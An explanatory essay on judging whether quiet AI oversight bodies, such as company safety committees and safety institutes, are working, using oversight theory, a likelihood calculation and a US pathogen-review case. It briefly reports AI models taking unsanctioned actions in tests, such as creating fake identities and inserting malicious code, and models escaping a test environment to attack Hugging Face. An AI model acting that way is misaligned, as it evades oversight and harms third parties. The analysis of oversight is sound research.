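# How to judge whether a quiet AI oversight body is working

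## What quiet oversight bodies are and why they may be quiet

An AI oversight body is a committee, institute, board or trust whose job is to check the safety decisions that others make about AI systems. Some disclose very little about their work. In November 2025, Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings (O'Brien, 2025). Six months later, he testified in court that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, according to a transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring.

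The quoted testimony gives no dates, so the two requests may have come before or after the interview. Either way, someone with only the committee's public record could not have told the committee apart from one that had never held anything back.

A body counts as quiet when it has little visible output for its remit, whatever the reason. Visible output means anything an outsider can see the body produce, such as reports, refusals, delays, conditions and public statements. How much output to expect depends on the remit. One published page a year may be about right for a panel that meets twice a year to advise on how a ministry buys software, but it would be very little for a board that reviews every new model at a large AI company.

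### Three kinds of body and what each can do

A government advisory committee is a group of experts, mostly from outside government, who meet, read papers and send advice to a minister or an agency. It can usually only advise, and the minister may ignore the advice. Its output is published advice, minutes and perhaps an annual report. An outsider also needs the government's written replies to see whether the advice had any effect.

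An AI safety institute is a government organisation with technical staff who test AI models, sometimes before the public can use them. It typically produces test results. For instance, the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). In some of them, a model tried to create fake online identities or insert malicious code into an open-source project. An institute's name doesn't show whether it can do more than test and report, such as delay a release, because that depends on its mandate and its agreements with companies.

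Some of an institute's work may also appear in other organisations' documents. In its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI states that it has worked with the US and UK institutes, and that it reports outside assessors' findings in its system cards (the technical documents that accompany a model) "where possible and relevant". OpenAI decides what is relevant, and its two examples are tests of its o1 model by Apollo and METR, which are independent labs, not government institutes. An institute can therefore look quieter than it is, and anyone counting its output should search companies' documents as well as the institute's own website.

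The third kind, the company safety board or trust, has the widest range of powers. OpenAI's committee can delay or forbid a release, at least on paper. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set the state's conditions for not objecting to OpenAI's restructuring, allows the committee to require safety measures, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Output from such a body would be an announced delay, a condition on a release, or a statement that it had reviewed a given model.

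Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a trust that works mainly by appointing people. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees, insulated from any financial interest in the company, who hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of its directors. When it announced a new trustee, Anthropic wrote that the trust also advises the board and the company's leadership. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), in early October 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats, one of them vacant. On these descriptions, the trust influences any one model through advice or through the directors it has chosen, and outsiders mostly see its appointments, which are rare. Counting the trust's reports would therefore be a poor way to measure it.

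### Six explanations for silence

From outside, all six of the following can look alike. The examples are invented.

An oversight body may be quiet because few problems arise. The people it oversees may be careful, or may fix faults early because they know the body will check. For example, a committee might review nine models in a year, find that the developers had already fixed every serious fault, and approve all nine without comment. This committee doesn't need fixing, though it would help everyone else by publicly confirming that it reviewed nine models.

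The body may be working hard without publishing. For example, an institute might find that a model gives usable help with making a poison, and the developer might close the gap within a week. Both might then keep quiet because a report would help others find the recipe. The remedy is to change the publishing rules rather than the body's members or powers. The rules could call for a summary without the dangerous detail, or a full report after a delay.

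Neglect means that the body could act and has reason to, but does not look or does not follow up. People usually mean this when they call a board asleep. For example, a safety board receives a long report every month, and for half a year no member asks about the warning on page forty. Such a board needs different members, or the same members with deadlines and a duty to answer each warning in writing.

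Capture is harder to see, because a captured body may be busy. Its decisions consistently favour the interests of those it oversees over its remit. One lenient decision may simply be correct, so evidence of capture has to come from a pattern of decisions. For example, the members of a review panel, several of whom hope for consulting work from the developer, might read every warning carefully and conclude each time that the launch can go ahead. The remedy is to change who appoints and pays the members, and what work they may take afterwards.

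A starved body does not get the cases, information, staff or members it needs to act. Often the problem is the referral, the step that brings a case to the body. Suppose company rules send only "major" models to the safety board, and for two years managers label every new model a minor update. Even a diligent, independent board would have no models to review. It needs a referral rule that managers cannot manipulate, and perhaps its own staff to notice when cases are not being referred.

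Finally, the body may lack the power to do anything that outsiders would notice. For example, an advisory committee might learn that a benefits agency is about to deploy a faulty system, but have no right to delay it. The committee sends two private letters, gets no reply, and stops writing. Fixing this requires changing the law, contract or charter that sets the body's powers.

These explanations can occur together, and one can cause another. Able people gradually leave a committee without power, and those who stay may stop reading its papers. A company that wants a compliant board can get one by controlling the information the board receives.

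OpenAI had an arrangement with that weakness in 2024. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, pointed out that the board learned about model risks from two internal groups. The Preparedness Team measured dangerous abilities and reported to the Safety Advisory Group, which decided what to send to the company's leadership and the board. By Caputo's reading, the chief executive controlled the membership of both groups, and the board depended on them for the facts it would need to overrule the chief executive. This design risked starving the board of information, but that does not prove that anyone withheld anything. OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness Team in the summer of 2026, CTech reported, citing the *Financial Times*.

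Misjudging why a body is quiet can make matters worse. If a legislature gives a veto to a captured body, the body's approvals carry more authority but are no more reliable. Extra staff will help a powerless committee write better letters, but the ministry can still ignore them. If a board sees only the few cases that managers choose to send, requiring it to publish will produce accurate reports about only those cases.

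### Why company boards are hard to judge from outside

Government bodies usually leave some record in statutes, budgets and legislative hearings. Company boards deliberate in private by default, and outsiders often cannot read a full account of their powers. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security", the phrase that sets the scope of its committee's approval right. The campaign also asks OpenAI to release the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. The memorandum requires OpenAI to give the contract behind the approval right to the California Attorney General, but not to show it to anyone else. As loops points out, the agreement that governs Anthropic's trust is not public either. Without documents like these, an outsider who suspects that an oversight body lacks power cannot easily confirm that or rule it out.

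Most of what outsiders learn about a quiet oversight body comes from the company it oversees. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". Readers of that sentence learn that the committee had a role, but not how often it met, what it asked for, or whether anyone had told it about earlier escapes.

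In September, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive to ask when the committee had learned of the breaches, what part it had played in the investigation, and whether the company had rejected or failed to carry out any of the committee's recommendations. That he had to ask suggests the committee had not published this information. Kolter's testimony came from a lawsuit that the committee had no part in starting, and nobody can count on a lawsuit each time a board goes quiet.

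A board's failures are also easier to see than its successes. A failure may lead to an incident that reporters investigate for weeks, but when the board succeeds, the public sees only a product that ships a month late. Products often ship late, so the public has no reason to connect the delay with a safety board. An outsider who judges boards by press coverage will therefore tend to underrate the good ones, and will miss bad ones that have been lucky so far.

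### Which presumption to start from

People who follow these bodies disagree about what to assume when there is little evidence. Some would presume a board weak until someone shows otherwise. They think boards in general seldom work well, especially in a crisis, because directors serve part-time and learn most of what they know from the managers they are supposed to check. In their view, a board's silence gives no reason to revise that presumption. The usual reply is that a confidential body cannot easily prove its worth and so deserves the benefit of the doubt. The first group answers that this difficulty may justify sympathy for the board, but without evidence there is still no reason to rate it more highly.

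Misplaced trust in the board can also do harm, because others rely on it. California accepted OpenAI's new corporate form partly because of the committee's powers. If the committee were weak, the state would have given up an objection for very little.

The other camp would allow for legitimate confidentiality. A report on an unfixed security flaw helps attackers, and a report on a model's knowledge of pathogens may help people seeking to do greater harm. Engineers may stop sharing their doubts with the board if they expect them to become public. On this view, a good body would keep some things confidential, and marking it down for doing so would reward boards for publicity. Kolter's case gives this argument some support, because his refusal to answer did not mean that the committee would never use its powers, and it had used them by May 2026 at the latest. The support is limited because two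 requests for delay are weak evidence unless we know how many the committee had reason to make.

An observer can side with neither camp, at least for a while. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a sharp critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic". He said the new commitments might matter a great deal or might remain words on paper, and "I think we don't know which one of those we're in yet." Ten months later he signed the Not For Private Gain report, which found "early warning signs" that OpenAI's nonprofit, whose board includes the committee, was not overseeing the company as the agreements intended. That concern rests mainly on events in those ten months, above all the Hugging Face attack, and on the lack of any sign of dedicated oversight staff.

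Much of the dispute is about what confidentiality can reasonably cover. It covers the details of a flaw, and often the name of an unreleased product. It is much harder to see how it covers the number of models a board reviewed last year, or whether managers told the board about an incident that has since become public. For company boards, a low starting estimate seems the better default, with an allowance for silence about details and little or none for silence about counts and dates. That estimate must change as evidence arrives. It also cannot show which of the six explanations is true, so it is not enough to identify a remedy.

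To explain a body's silence, it makes sense to first estimate how often a healthy body would be silent anyway, since that limits what an investigator can infer from silence. Next come the body's powers and its supply of cases, which an investigator can sometimes establish easily from documents. After that, the investigator can look for changes that developers made before any formal decision, trace what became of the body's advice, and compare its record with known incidents. At this stage, neglect and capture begin to look different. Planted cases (test cases with a known fault) and outside inspection come last because they need the body's cooperation or someone with authority over it.

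## Working out how much silence proves

Silence is evidence against an oversight body only if a working body would probably have spoken up. Political scientists debated this point in the 1980s when studying the US Congress, which is supposed to supervise the federal agencies it creates. Congress held few hearings on most agencies, and its members often knew little about what the agencies did. Many scholars concluded that Congress was neglecting its job. Others answered that a legislature in firm control of its agencies would look just as inactive.

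### Why effective oversight can look idle

The second group relied on an idea that the political scientist Carl Friedrich, in the 1930s, called the rule of anticipated reactions. People who know that someone can block or punish them tend to work out in advance what that person would object to and avoid it, which leaves nothing to veto. If a developer drops a risky feature because it expects the safety board to refuse it, the board's minutes will contain no refusal, even though the board caused the change.

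Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control*, applied this idea to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law and some competition law. *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* had made their argument for general readers a year earlier. They argued that congressional committees use the budget to reward agencies that please the committee members' constituents. Members also influence who becomes a commissioner long before the public confirmation hearing, and their staff monitor the agency informally. Hearings and investigations take a lot of time, so Congress saves them for agencies that get out of hand. The better this reserve power works, which Weingast and Moran called the "club behind the door", the less often anyone sees Congress use it.

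They recognized that rare and superficial hearings could mean either that Congress was in control or that it had lost control, so they looked for other evidence. A later essay from AIER, an American free-market think tank, is less cautious. It compares Congress's unused sanctions to nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since August 1945, and treats the lack of any need to use the sanctions as evidence of their power. But everyone already knows that nuclear weapons work, whereas a safety board's veto may go unused either because developers fear it or because they know the board will never use it.

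McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, gave a different reason for the missing hearings. They distinguished "police patrol" oversight, in which Congress itself looks for trouble at an agency, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups watch the agency, and steps in when one of them complains. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list reading documents, commissioning studies, observing in the field and holding hearings as examples of police patrols. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators who want to be re-elected prefer alarms, which direct them to the violations that voters and interest groups care about. A Congress that relies on alarms will look idle whenever nobody complains.

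For AI, how much silence proves depends largely on who is in a position to complain. People who lose a benefit because of a faulty government system at least know that the payment has stopped. Hardly anyone outside a company can complain about a model that it has not released. Employees and hired testers can, but they may have signed confidentiality agreements or fear for their jobs. A company board that waits for complaints about unreleased models may therefore hear none, however bad the models are.

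### The test on the Federal Trade Commission

To choose between their theory and the theory of a neglectful Congress, Weingast and Moran needed a case where the two predicted different things. The FTC looked like an unpromising choice. In the 1970s it tried to curb television advertising to children, sued the largest oil producers and cereal makers, and investigated insurers, used-car dealers, undertakers and opticians. Congress turned against the agency in the autumn of 1979. Senators attacked it in hearings, and over the next two years Congress halted the children's advertising case and the most controversial investigations. In the spring of 1980 Congress let the FTC's funding lapse, which left the agency two days to close down, and then restored the money. The FTC went on to drop nearly all of its controversial cases, according to a passage from the 1983 paper that AIER quotes. Most commentators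 thought the agency had been out of control and Congress had been slow to notice.

Weingast and Moran thought the overseer's preferences had changed. They concentrated on the Senate subcommittee on consumer affairs, which had 14 members in 1976. After that year's election it shrank to six, and only two of them had sat on it before. Members' average length of service fell from 5.6 years to 1.7. Weingast and Moran measured what members wanted by the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby group, gives legislators for their votes. These scores alone predicted 82 percent of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. Between 1977 and 1979 the subcommittee's average score fell from 57 to 26, while the full Senate's fell only from 46 to 38.

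Weingast and Moran's statistical test used an earlier period, 1964 to 1976. The FTC enforces many laws and has to choose how to divide its cases among them. If it followed the subcommittee's wishes, it should bring a larger share of its cases under the newer consumer laws when the subcommittee is more liberal. One such law is the Truth in Lending Act, which makes lenders disclose the cost of credit. The share under older laws, such as the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small businesses from price discrimination, should shrink. Weingast and Moran found both patterns.

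This is better evidence than a count of hearings, because it compares what the agency did with what its overseers wanted as their wishes changed. But the estimates stop in 1976, just before the largest change in the subcommittee, so for the late 1970s they only predict a fall in Truth in Lending cases. In those years the agency did not adjust before Congress punished it. Weingast and Moran blamed the many cases already under way and perhaps a stubborn chairman, Michael Pertschuk, who had come from the staff of the old Senate committee. Even if they were right, the agency failed to adapt in advance when its overseers' wishes changed most, and oversight then became very visible.

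Two critics wrote to Regulation, the magazine that had published the 1982 article. Paul Chassy, of the Catholic University of America's law school, pointed out that Wendell Ford, the subcommittee's new chairman, had a low ADA score but a good record on consumer protection, and had firmly supported the FTC in the past. Chassy also explained the changes in caseload differently, saying that Robinson-Patman cases fell mainly because Paul Rand Dixon left as FTC chairman, and that consumer cases fell because the agency had turned to writing general rules. Robert Katzmann, of the Brookings Institution, objected that the test ignored the House of Representatives. He added that the subcommittee had changed just as business lobbyists were becoming more skilled and the public's view of government intervention was shifting, and that a study of one subcommittee could not separate these causes.

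Weingast and Moran replied that the system they described included energetic officials, who may propose what they like, though only proposals that please the right constituents survive. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because an agency acting on its own ideas now looks much like one acting for Congress. The dispute continued in the *Journal of Political Economy* with Muris's comment, *Regulatory Policymaking at the Federal Trade Commission* (1986), and Weingast and Moran's reply, *Congress and Regulatory Agency Choice* (1986). According to Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, a set of anonymous graduate-student notes, the 1983 statistics had serious problems and the pair redid them with a co-author. The FTC case makes quiet control believable, but it is poor evidence of how common such control is.

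### What a defence based on deterrence has to show

Terry Moe, another political scientist, attacked the theory of congressional control in 1987. Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, quote his verdict that the theory offers "little more than an assertion", backed by references to rewards and sanctions that supposedly work. Moe argued that it left out the agencies' own motives and resources, which might lead them to ignore or sidestep what Congress wanted. Congress's power to cut a budget does not prove that officials shape their work around the threat.

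Anyone who defends a quiet body by appealing to deterrence needs evidence that the people it oversees change their behaviour when the overseer's wishes or powers change. Without that evidence, the same defence would excuse any idle body.

Suppose the chair of a review committee claims that no dangerous system has reached the public because developers fear the committee. The claim can be tested if the committee stops sitting for six months, gains a veto, or replaces a lenient chair with a strict one. If developers' proposals are just as careful during the six months without it, fear of the committee probably wasn't keeping them careful. Early drafts can also help test the claim, as can applications like those that US surveillance court staff send back before a judge rules.

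Ban and Hill looked for an effect of this kind across the US government. They studied improper payments, which are payments that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount, such as unemployment benefit paid to a fraudster. Members of both parties want fewer of them, so there is little doubt about what Congress wants. An agency's rate of improper payments fell slightly in the years after its officials testified about them. The average effect of a hearing was about a tenth the size of a 1 percent fall in one programme that the White House budget office had once praised as a success. Across the programmes that had to audit their payments, the average rate rose from 4.0 percent in 2005 to 5.9 percent in 2021, despite scores of hearings and five new laws.

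This finding makes it harder to assume that anticipated reactions have a large effect, but it doesn't refute the idea. Ban and Hill measured what a hearing adds to the standing threat of oversight, and agencies feel that threat whether or not Congress holds hearings. The finding also shows that an overseer can be publicly active for two decades without getting much of what it wants, so visible output doesn't prove success either.

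### Calculating the chance of silence

How much a silence proves depends on four numbers. Let r be the number of issues each year that a working body should act on, c the chance that the body catches any one of them, v the chance that a catch becomes visible to outsiders, and t the number of years the silence has lasted.

Outsiders should then see r × c × v × t catches on average. If four issues arise each year, there are eight over two years. A body that catches 80 percent of them makes 6.4 catches on average, and if a quarter of catches become visible, outsiders should see 1.6.

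An average of 1.6 still leaves some chance of seeing none. To find it, divide the two years into 730 days. The chance of a visible catch on any one day is 1.6 divided by 730, or about 0.22 percent, so each day has a 99.78 percent chance of passing quietly. Complete silence takes 730 quiet days in a row, and 0.9978 multiplied by itself 730 times comes to about 0.20. With ever shorter slices of time, the answer settles on a simple formula:

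Probability of no visible output = exp(−r × c × v × t)

Here exp(−x) means 1 divided by e to the power x, where e is about 2.718. The formula assumes that issues arise at a steady rate, and that neither the issues nor the decisions to publish affect one another.

A body that is asleep and catches only 5 percent of issues, perhaps because a member happens to read the right page, makes an average of 0.4 catches in two years, of which outsiders should see 0.1. Its chance of complete silence is about 0.90, against 0.20 for the working body. Dividing 0.90 by 0.20 gives the likelihood ratio, which means the silence is about 4.5 times as probable if the body is asleep as if it is working.

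To turn the ratio into a probability, an observer needs a prior, which is an estimate made before considering the silence. Suppose the observer thinks that one in three such bodies is asleep and the rest work. Out of 300 bodies, 100 are asleep, and about 90 of those stay silent for two years. Of the 200 working bodies, about 40 also stay silent. About 90 of the 130 silent bodies are therefore asleep, so two years of silence raises the observer's estimate that a body is asleep from 33 percent to about 69 percent. An observer who began at 50 percent would end at about 82 percent.

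The result depends heavily on how visible catches are and whether a working body prevents issues. In the last two rows of the table, the working body deters three quarters of the issues, so it faces one a year while the sleeping body still faces four.

| Assumptions | Chance of silence if working | Chance of silence if asleep | Likelihood ratio for "asleep" | Chance of being asleep, from a prior of one in three |
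|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every catch becomes visible (v = 1) | 0.002 | 0.67 | about 400 | 99.5% |
| One catch in four becomes visible (v = 0.25) | 0.20 | 0.90 | about 4.5 | 69% |
| One catch in twenty becomes visible (v = 0.05) | 0.73 | 0.98 | about 1.35 | 40% |
| v = 1, and a working body deters three quarters of issues | 0.20 | 0.67 | about 3.3 | 62% |
| v = 0.25, and a working body deters three quarters of issues | 0.67 | 0.90 | about 1.35 | 40% |

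Leaving deterrence aside, the ratio depends on r, v and t only through their product, which is the number of issues that would have become visible if caught. With these values of c, the product has to reach four before silence favours "asleep" by twenty to one. If four issues arise each year and one in four catches becomes visible, that takes four years of silence.

The calculation compares a sleeping body only with a working one. A starved body may also catch 5 percent of issues, because managers send it hardly any cases, and it is then exactly as likely to be silent as the sleeping body. Captured and powerless bodies may understand every issue and still produce nothing outsiders can see. Silence therefore makes all of these explanations more likely and "working" less likely, but it barely helps in choosing among them.

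A body that relies on fire alarms may have a low c even if its members are diligent. Suppose somebody notices half of the issues and complains about two in five of those, and the body acts on nine complaints in ten. It then catches 18 percent of all issues. With v at 0.25, two years of silence are only about 1.3 times as likely from an "asleep" body as from this one. The most direct way to measure c is to submit planted cases, which usually requires the body's cooperation.

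### When silence is a policy

The formula treats each catch as having the same chance of becoming public, independently of the others. But many bodies have a confidentiality rule that covers every catch.

Suppose an observer knows that a quarter of similar bodies announce everything they catch and the rest announce nothing, but not which kind this one is. On average, one catch in four still becomes visible, as in the main example. But a working body now has at least a 75 percent chance of silence, because it may be one that announces nothing. The likelihood ratio falls from 4.5 to about 1.2. Waiting longer doesn't help much, because the ratio can never rise above 1.33.

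OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee looks closer to this second case, since its two requests for delay became public through court testimony. When a body has such a rule, an observer learns more from finding out what the rule covers than from counting another quiet year.

The value of v also depends on where the observer looks. Many studies of Congress measured oversight by counting hearings. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin 2023) used a broader definition and found that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had supposed. Some of the apparent lack of oversight came from how scholars had counted it. An observer who checks only an AI institute's website could make the same mistake. Before using a low count as evidence, the observer should list every place where a catch could have left a trace and search each of them.

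### How much deterrence to allow for

Deterrence can weaken the evidence from silence even when a body publishes everything. In the table, the ratio falls from about 400 to 3.3 if a working body deters three quarters of issues. If it deters more than fifteen issues in sixteen, it has so little left to catch that it makes fewer catches than the sleeping body makes by luck, and silence becomes mild evidence that the body works. AIER's comparison with nuclear weapons holds only if the threat of being caught deters about that much.

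Such a threat is possible, but a defender who can choose any amount of deterrence can produce any ratio. They should therefore choose a figure before looking at the body's record, and support it with the kind of evidence Moe's objection calls for. Ban and Hill's small effects suggest that three quarters is already generous, at least for an overseer whose main tool is a public hearing. A board that can forbid a release may well deter developers more, but if they have never seen it refuse anything, they have little reason to believe it would.

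A sleeping body can also deter developers, as long as they do not know it is asleep. If they are equally careful under either kind of body, one issue a year arises in both cases, and the ratio with every catch visible is about 4.5 instead of 3.3. This effect may not last, because developers usually learn quickly whether anyone reads what they submit.

### Estimating how many issues arose

The number in the formula that usually deserves the most work is r. The calendar gives t, the values of c describe the two kinds of body the observer wants to compare, and the body's publishing rules partly limit v. But an observer often has only a guess at r, which can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. With v at 0.25 and two years of silence, the likelihood ratio is about 1.5 if one issue arises a year, 4.5 if four do, and 90 if twelve do.

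Observers can avoid some of this error by counting only issues that fall within the body's remit and are serious enough that a working body would refuse, delay, attach a condition or demand a fix. Someone who counts every software bug might put r at 40 and get a ratio of more than three million against a good board.

For a company board, the simplest estimate of r multiplies the number of model releases a year by the share likely to have a fault of the required kind. Suppose a company releases ten models a year, and outside tests of similar models find such a fault in two out of five. Then r is 4. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a release. The same company might have three releases a year if only major models count, or thirty if updates do too, and the same share of faults would give an r of 1.2 or 12. Updates probably have fewer serious faults each, so the observer should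 estimate their fault rate separately. The count should include models used only inside the company if the board's remit covers them.

If a comparable body publishes how many cases it reviewed and how many it acted on, an observer can use those figures to make another estimate of how many issues arise. The number it acted on includes only the issues it caught, so a body that faces four issues a year and catches three quarters of them will intervene three times. The observer then has to adjust for differences in caseload, and bodies willing to publish their numbers may not be typical.

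An even better source is a list of issues that someone compiled without regard to whether the overseer acted. With such a list, you can calculate the share of issues the overseer acted on, which you can't do from a count of hearings alone. The audits behind Ban and Hill's study are similar, because auditors check a sample of payments whether or not any committee has shown an interest. Nobody can yet randomly sample an AI company's safety decisions from outside, but a regulator with access to its files could.

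Public databases of AI incidents are easier to use, but they tend to make r too low because they contain only the problems that the body missed and somebody then reported. If four issues arise each year and the body catches 80 percent, 0.8 a year get through. If people report half of those, the database gains 0.4 a year, a tenth of the true figure. An observer who used 0.4 for r would get a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 instead of 4.5, and would dismiss a silence that deserved attention. Duplicates raise the estimate, since twenty news stories about one failure can become several entries.

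The number of reports also depends on how hard people look. Ban and Hill found that an agency's measured rate of improper payments tended to rise in the year of a hearing and fall later. From the transcripts, they judged that officials had probably started searching harder and found errors that were already there. A company that improves its testing may likewise report more incidents even as its models get safer.

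An oversight body that neglects its work lets nearly everything through, so a high incident count is itself a reason to suspect neglect. But an observer who has used incidents to estimate r should not also cite them as separate evidence of neglect, because that would count them twice.

Any estimate of r will be rough, so the observer should work with a range. Putting the middle of the range into the formula overstates what silence proves. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1 or 7, which averages 4. With v at 0.25, a working body has a 67 percent chance of two silent years if r is 1 and a 6 percent chance if r is 7, for an average of about 37 percent. A sleeping body's chance averages about 91 percent, so the ratio is about 2.5. Using 4 for r would have given 4.5. The ratio is lower with the range because silence can also mean that few issues arose, which is more likely if r is 1. Starting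 from a prior of one in three, a ratio of 2.5 raises the chance that the body is asleep to about 55 percent, which justifies looking further but not replacing its members.

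## Checking that the body can act and is sent cases

An investigator can often tell from documents whether a body can act, before judging anyone's motives. A committee with a lapsed charter or empty seats will be silent however diligent its members might be. The check has six parts.

| What to check | Where an outsider can look | What its absence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A current charter | The founding law, order or board resolution, and public registers of committees | The body has no authority to act, or nobody cared enough to renew it |
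| Enough members for a quorum | Member lists, appointment notices, news of resignations | The body cannot take decisions, and whoever appoints members is starving it |
| Meetings | Public notices, minutes, annual reports, testimony | Members are not deciding anything together |
| Staff and budget of its own | Budget documents, staff lists, job advertisements | The body depends on the people it oversees for its facts |
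| A right to information | The charter, contract or law that sets its powers | The body learns only what others volunteer |
| A working referral route | The rule for which cases go to the body, and a count of those that arrived | The body may see few of the cases it exists to judge |

A missing document is stronger evidence for some bodies than for others. US law requires most federal advisory committees to file a charter and renew it every two years, so a missing charter is strong evidence that a committee has lapsed. No such law covers the staffing of a company board like OpenAI's, so if an outsider finds no trace of staff there, that is much weaker evidence that the board has none.

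Passing the check proves little, because neglectful and captured bodies also hold meetings, but failing it is stronger evidence that a body isn't working. Suppose that 95 percent of working bodies meet regularly and 70 percent of neglectful ones do. Regular meetings are then only about 1.4 times as likely in a working body as in a neglectful one, while a lack of regular meetings is six times as likely in a neglectful body as in a working one.

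The referral route is the part outsiders most easily miss, and the history of a US health department committee shows how much can depend on it.

### How pathogen research reached its review committee

In 2012, scientists published two experiments in which they had altered bird flu viruses so the viruses could spread between mammals. The US government paused funding for some research of this kind in 2014. In 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set up a committee to review proposals for similar work before funding it.

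The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the arrangement in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). A scientist first applied to a funding agency, usually the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the proposal went through ordinary scientific review. If the agency was considering funding the work, its staff had to assess whether it could reasonably be expected to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH most involved in such research, a programme officer reviewed the proposal first, and an internal committee then decided whether to refer it.

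The HHS committee saw the proposal only after that. It weighed the risks and benefits, considered whether the laboratory could do the work safely, and sent the agency a recommendation, which the agency could reject. The committee could not call in proposals itself, so the agency considering funding an experiment also decided whether the committee would see it.

The definition further limited which research was sent for review. A potential pandemic pathogen had to be one that was likely both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and an enhanced one had to result from making a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. The policy excluded pathogens found in nature, surveillance work, and activities connected with making vaccines.

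### What the committee did with the cases it got

By September 2022 the committee had reviewed three proposals, all from NIAID, one of 27 institutes and centres at NIH. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told GAO that it had received no funding requests for such research, and the Food and Drug Administration told GAO that it had funded none.

The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the HHS agency that coordinated the committee, gives a final total of four projects in its *Research Reviews*. Two arrived in 2018, one in 2019 and one in 2024. The committee received none from 2020 to 2023, when a pandemic had made the subject a matter of public debate.

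The committee reviewed few cases, but its decisions suggest that it was working. According to ASPR, it accepted the two 2018 projects with changes meant to lower the risks and raise the benefits, and those changes became conditions of the awards. It found the enhanced-pathogen parts of the other two projects unacceptable as proposed, and NIAID did not fund those parts. In GAO's milder account of the 2019 case, the committee found the proposal acceptable with extra safety measures, and NIH funded it after the applicants switched to other methods. In both accounts, the enhanced-pathogen work did not go ahead.

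So the committee objected or asked for changes in all four cases. That is hard to reconcile with neglect, but it suggests that the filter may be referring too few projects. If every project that reached the committee needed changes, some of those just below the referral threshold probably did too. Four cases are too few to settle the matter, and very little research of this kind may have existed.

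A better estimate requires knowing how many projects could have been sent to the committee. NIH had identified 21 projects or awards with experiments that fell under the 2014 pause, and two of those were among the committee's four cases. The comparison is rough because the pause covered work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful, even if the result would not be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Scientists may also have dropped some experiments during the pause. But an investigator can still ask what happened to the other 19 and who decided that the committee need not see them.

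The committee's strongest decisions were the hardest to see. HHS published descriptions of proposals once an agency had decided to fund them, but ASPR withholds information about proposals that nobody funded. A search of the public grants database would have found the two projects that the committee let through, but not the one that NIAID turned down entirely in 2024. In the formula for silence, v was close to zero for the decisions that would have shown the committee at work.

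### Why so few cases arrived

GAO found that the policy set no standard for "reasonably anticipated". One expert said some people might take the phrase to mean that an experiment was more likely than not to produce a dangerous pathogen, and others that it was certain to. Staff would refer an experiment with a 60 percent chance of producing one to the committee only under the first reading. Under either reading, they could choose not to refer an experiment with a 30 percent chance, which is a high risk when the result could be a pandemic.

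Officials at HHS and CDC accepted that clearer criteria would help, while NIH officials thought the criteria were already well defined. But NIAID, which is part of NIH, had written its own guidance telling staff to err on the side of inclusion. GAO reasoned that NIAID would probably not have done this if the criteria had been clear enough.

In one disputed case, the referral decision depended on the wording. NIH funded the research group EcoHealth Alliance, which passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The HHS inspector general reported in *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* that NIH had used its discretion not to refer this research, because it had decided that the work was not reasonably anticipated to involve an enhanced pathogen. NIH attached a special condition to the awards instead. It then did not follow up on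 a late progress report until nearly two years after the due date. When NIH staff evaluated that report, they concluded that EcoHealth should have reported this type of research immediately.

The case shows that NIH could settle a borderline case alone and that the committee had no way to find out. It doesn't prove that NIH was wrong to keep the research from the committee, because EcoHealth disputes that the experiment showed enhanced virus growth and HHS OIG did not assess the science. HHS OIG advised NIH to check whether NIAID staff were in fact erring on the side of inclusion. This check is useful for any referral route because it covers the cases that staff kept back, which a review of the committee's own files would miss.

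GAO could not judge whether the committee had the expertise it needed, because HHS did not publish the members' names or qualifications. The chair said that confidentiality protected the members, since department staff had received threats over this kind of research. GAO suggested that HHS could share members' qualifications and explain how they applied the review criteria without exposing anyone.

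The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, had been reviewing the same policy. In draft findings presented nine days after GAO's report, NSABB (2023) said the committee appeared to have the right expertise. Most of its criticism was about which cases reached the committee. It called the definitions too narrow and wanted work on any pathogen to be referred if the result was likely both to be at least moderately transmissible or virulent and to pose a severe threat to public health or national security. It wanted to end the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work, with an urgent review for research that could not wait. It also wanted scientists and their institutions to help identify such research, which the policy had left largely to the funding agencies. The board approved its report with minor changes on the day it presented the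 draft, according to Dev in *NSABB Recommends New Biosecurity Oversight Framework*.

The advisory board, NSABB, also went through a quiet period. In January 2020, HHS asked it for advice on how openly to share information about this research. The public meetings NSABB listed as sources for its review took place in January 2020 and September 2022, with the pandemic in between. A long gap between meetings can have an innocent cause, but the advice arrived three years after HHS first asked for it.

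The committee was thus starved, mainly by a vague and narrow referral rule.

### The replacement policy

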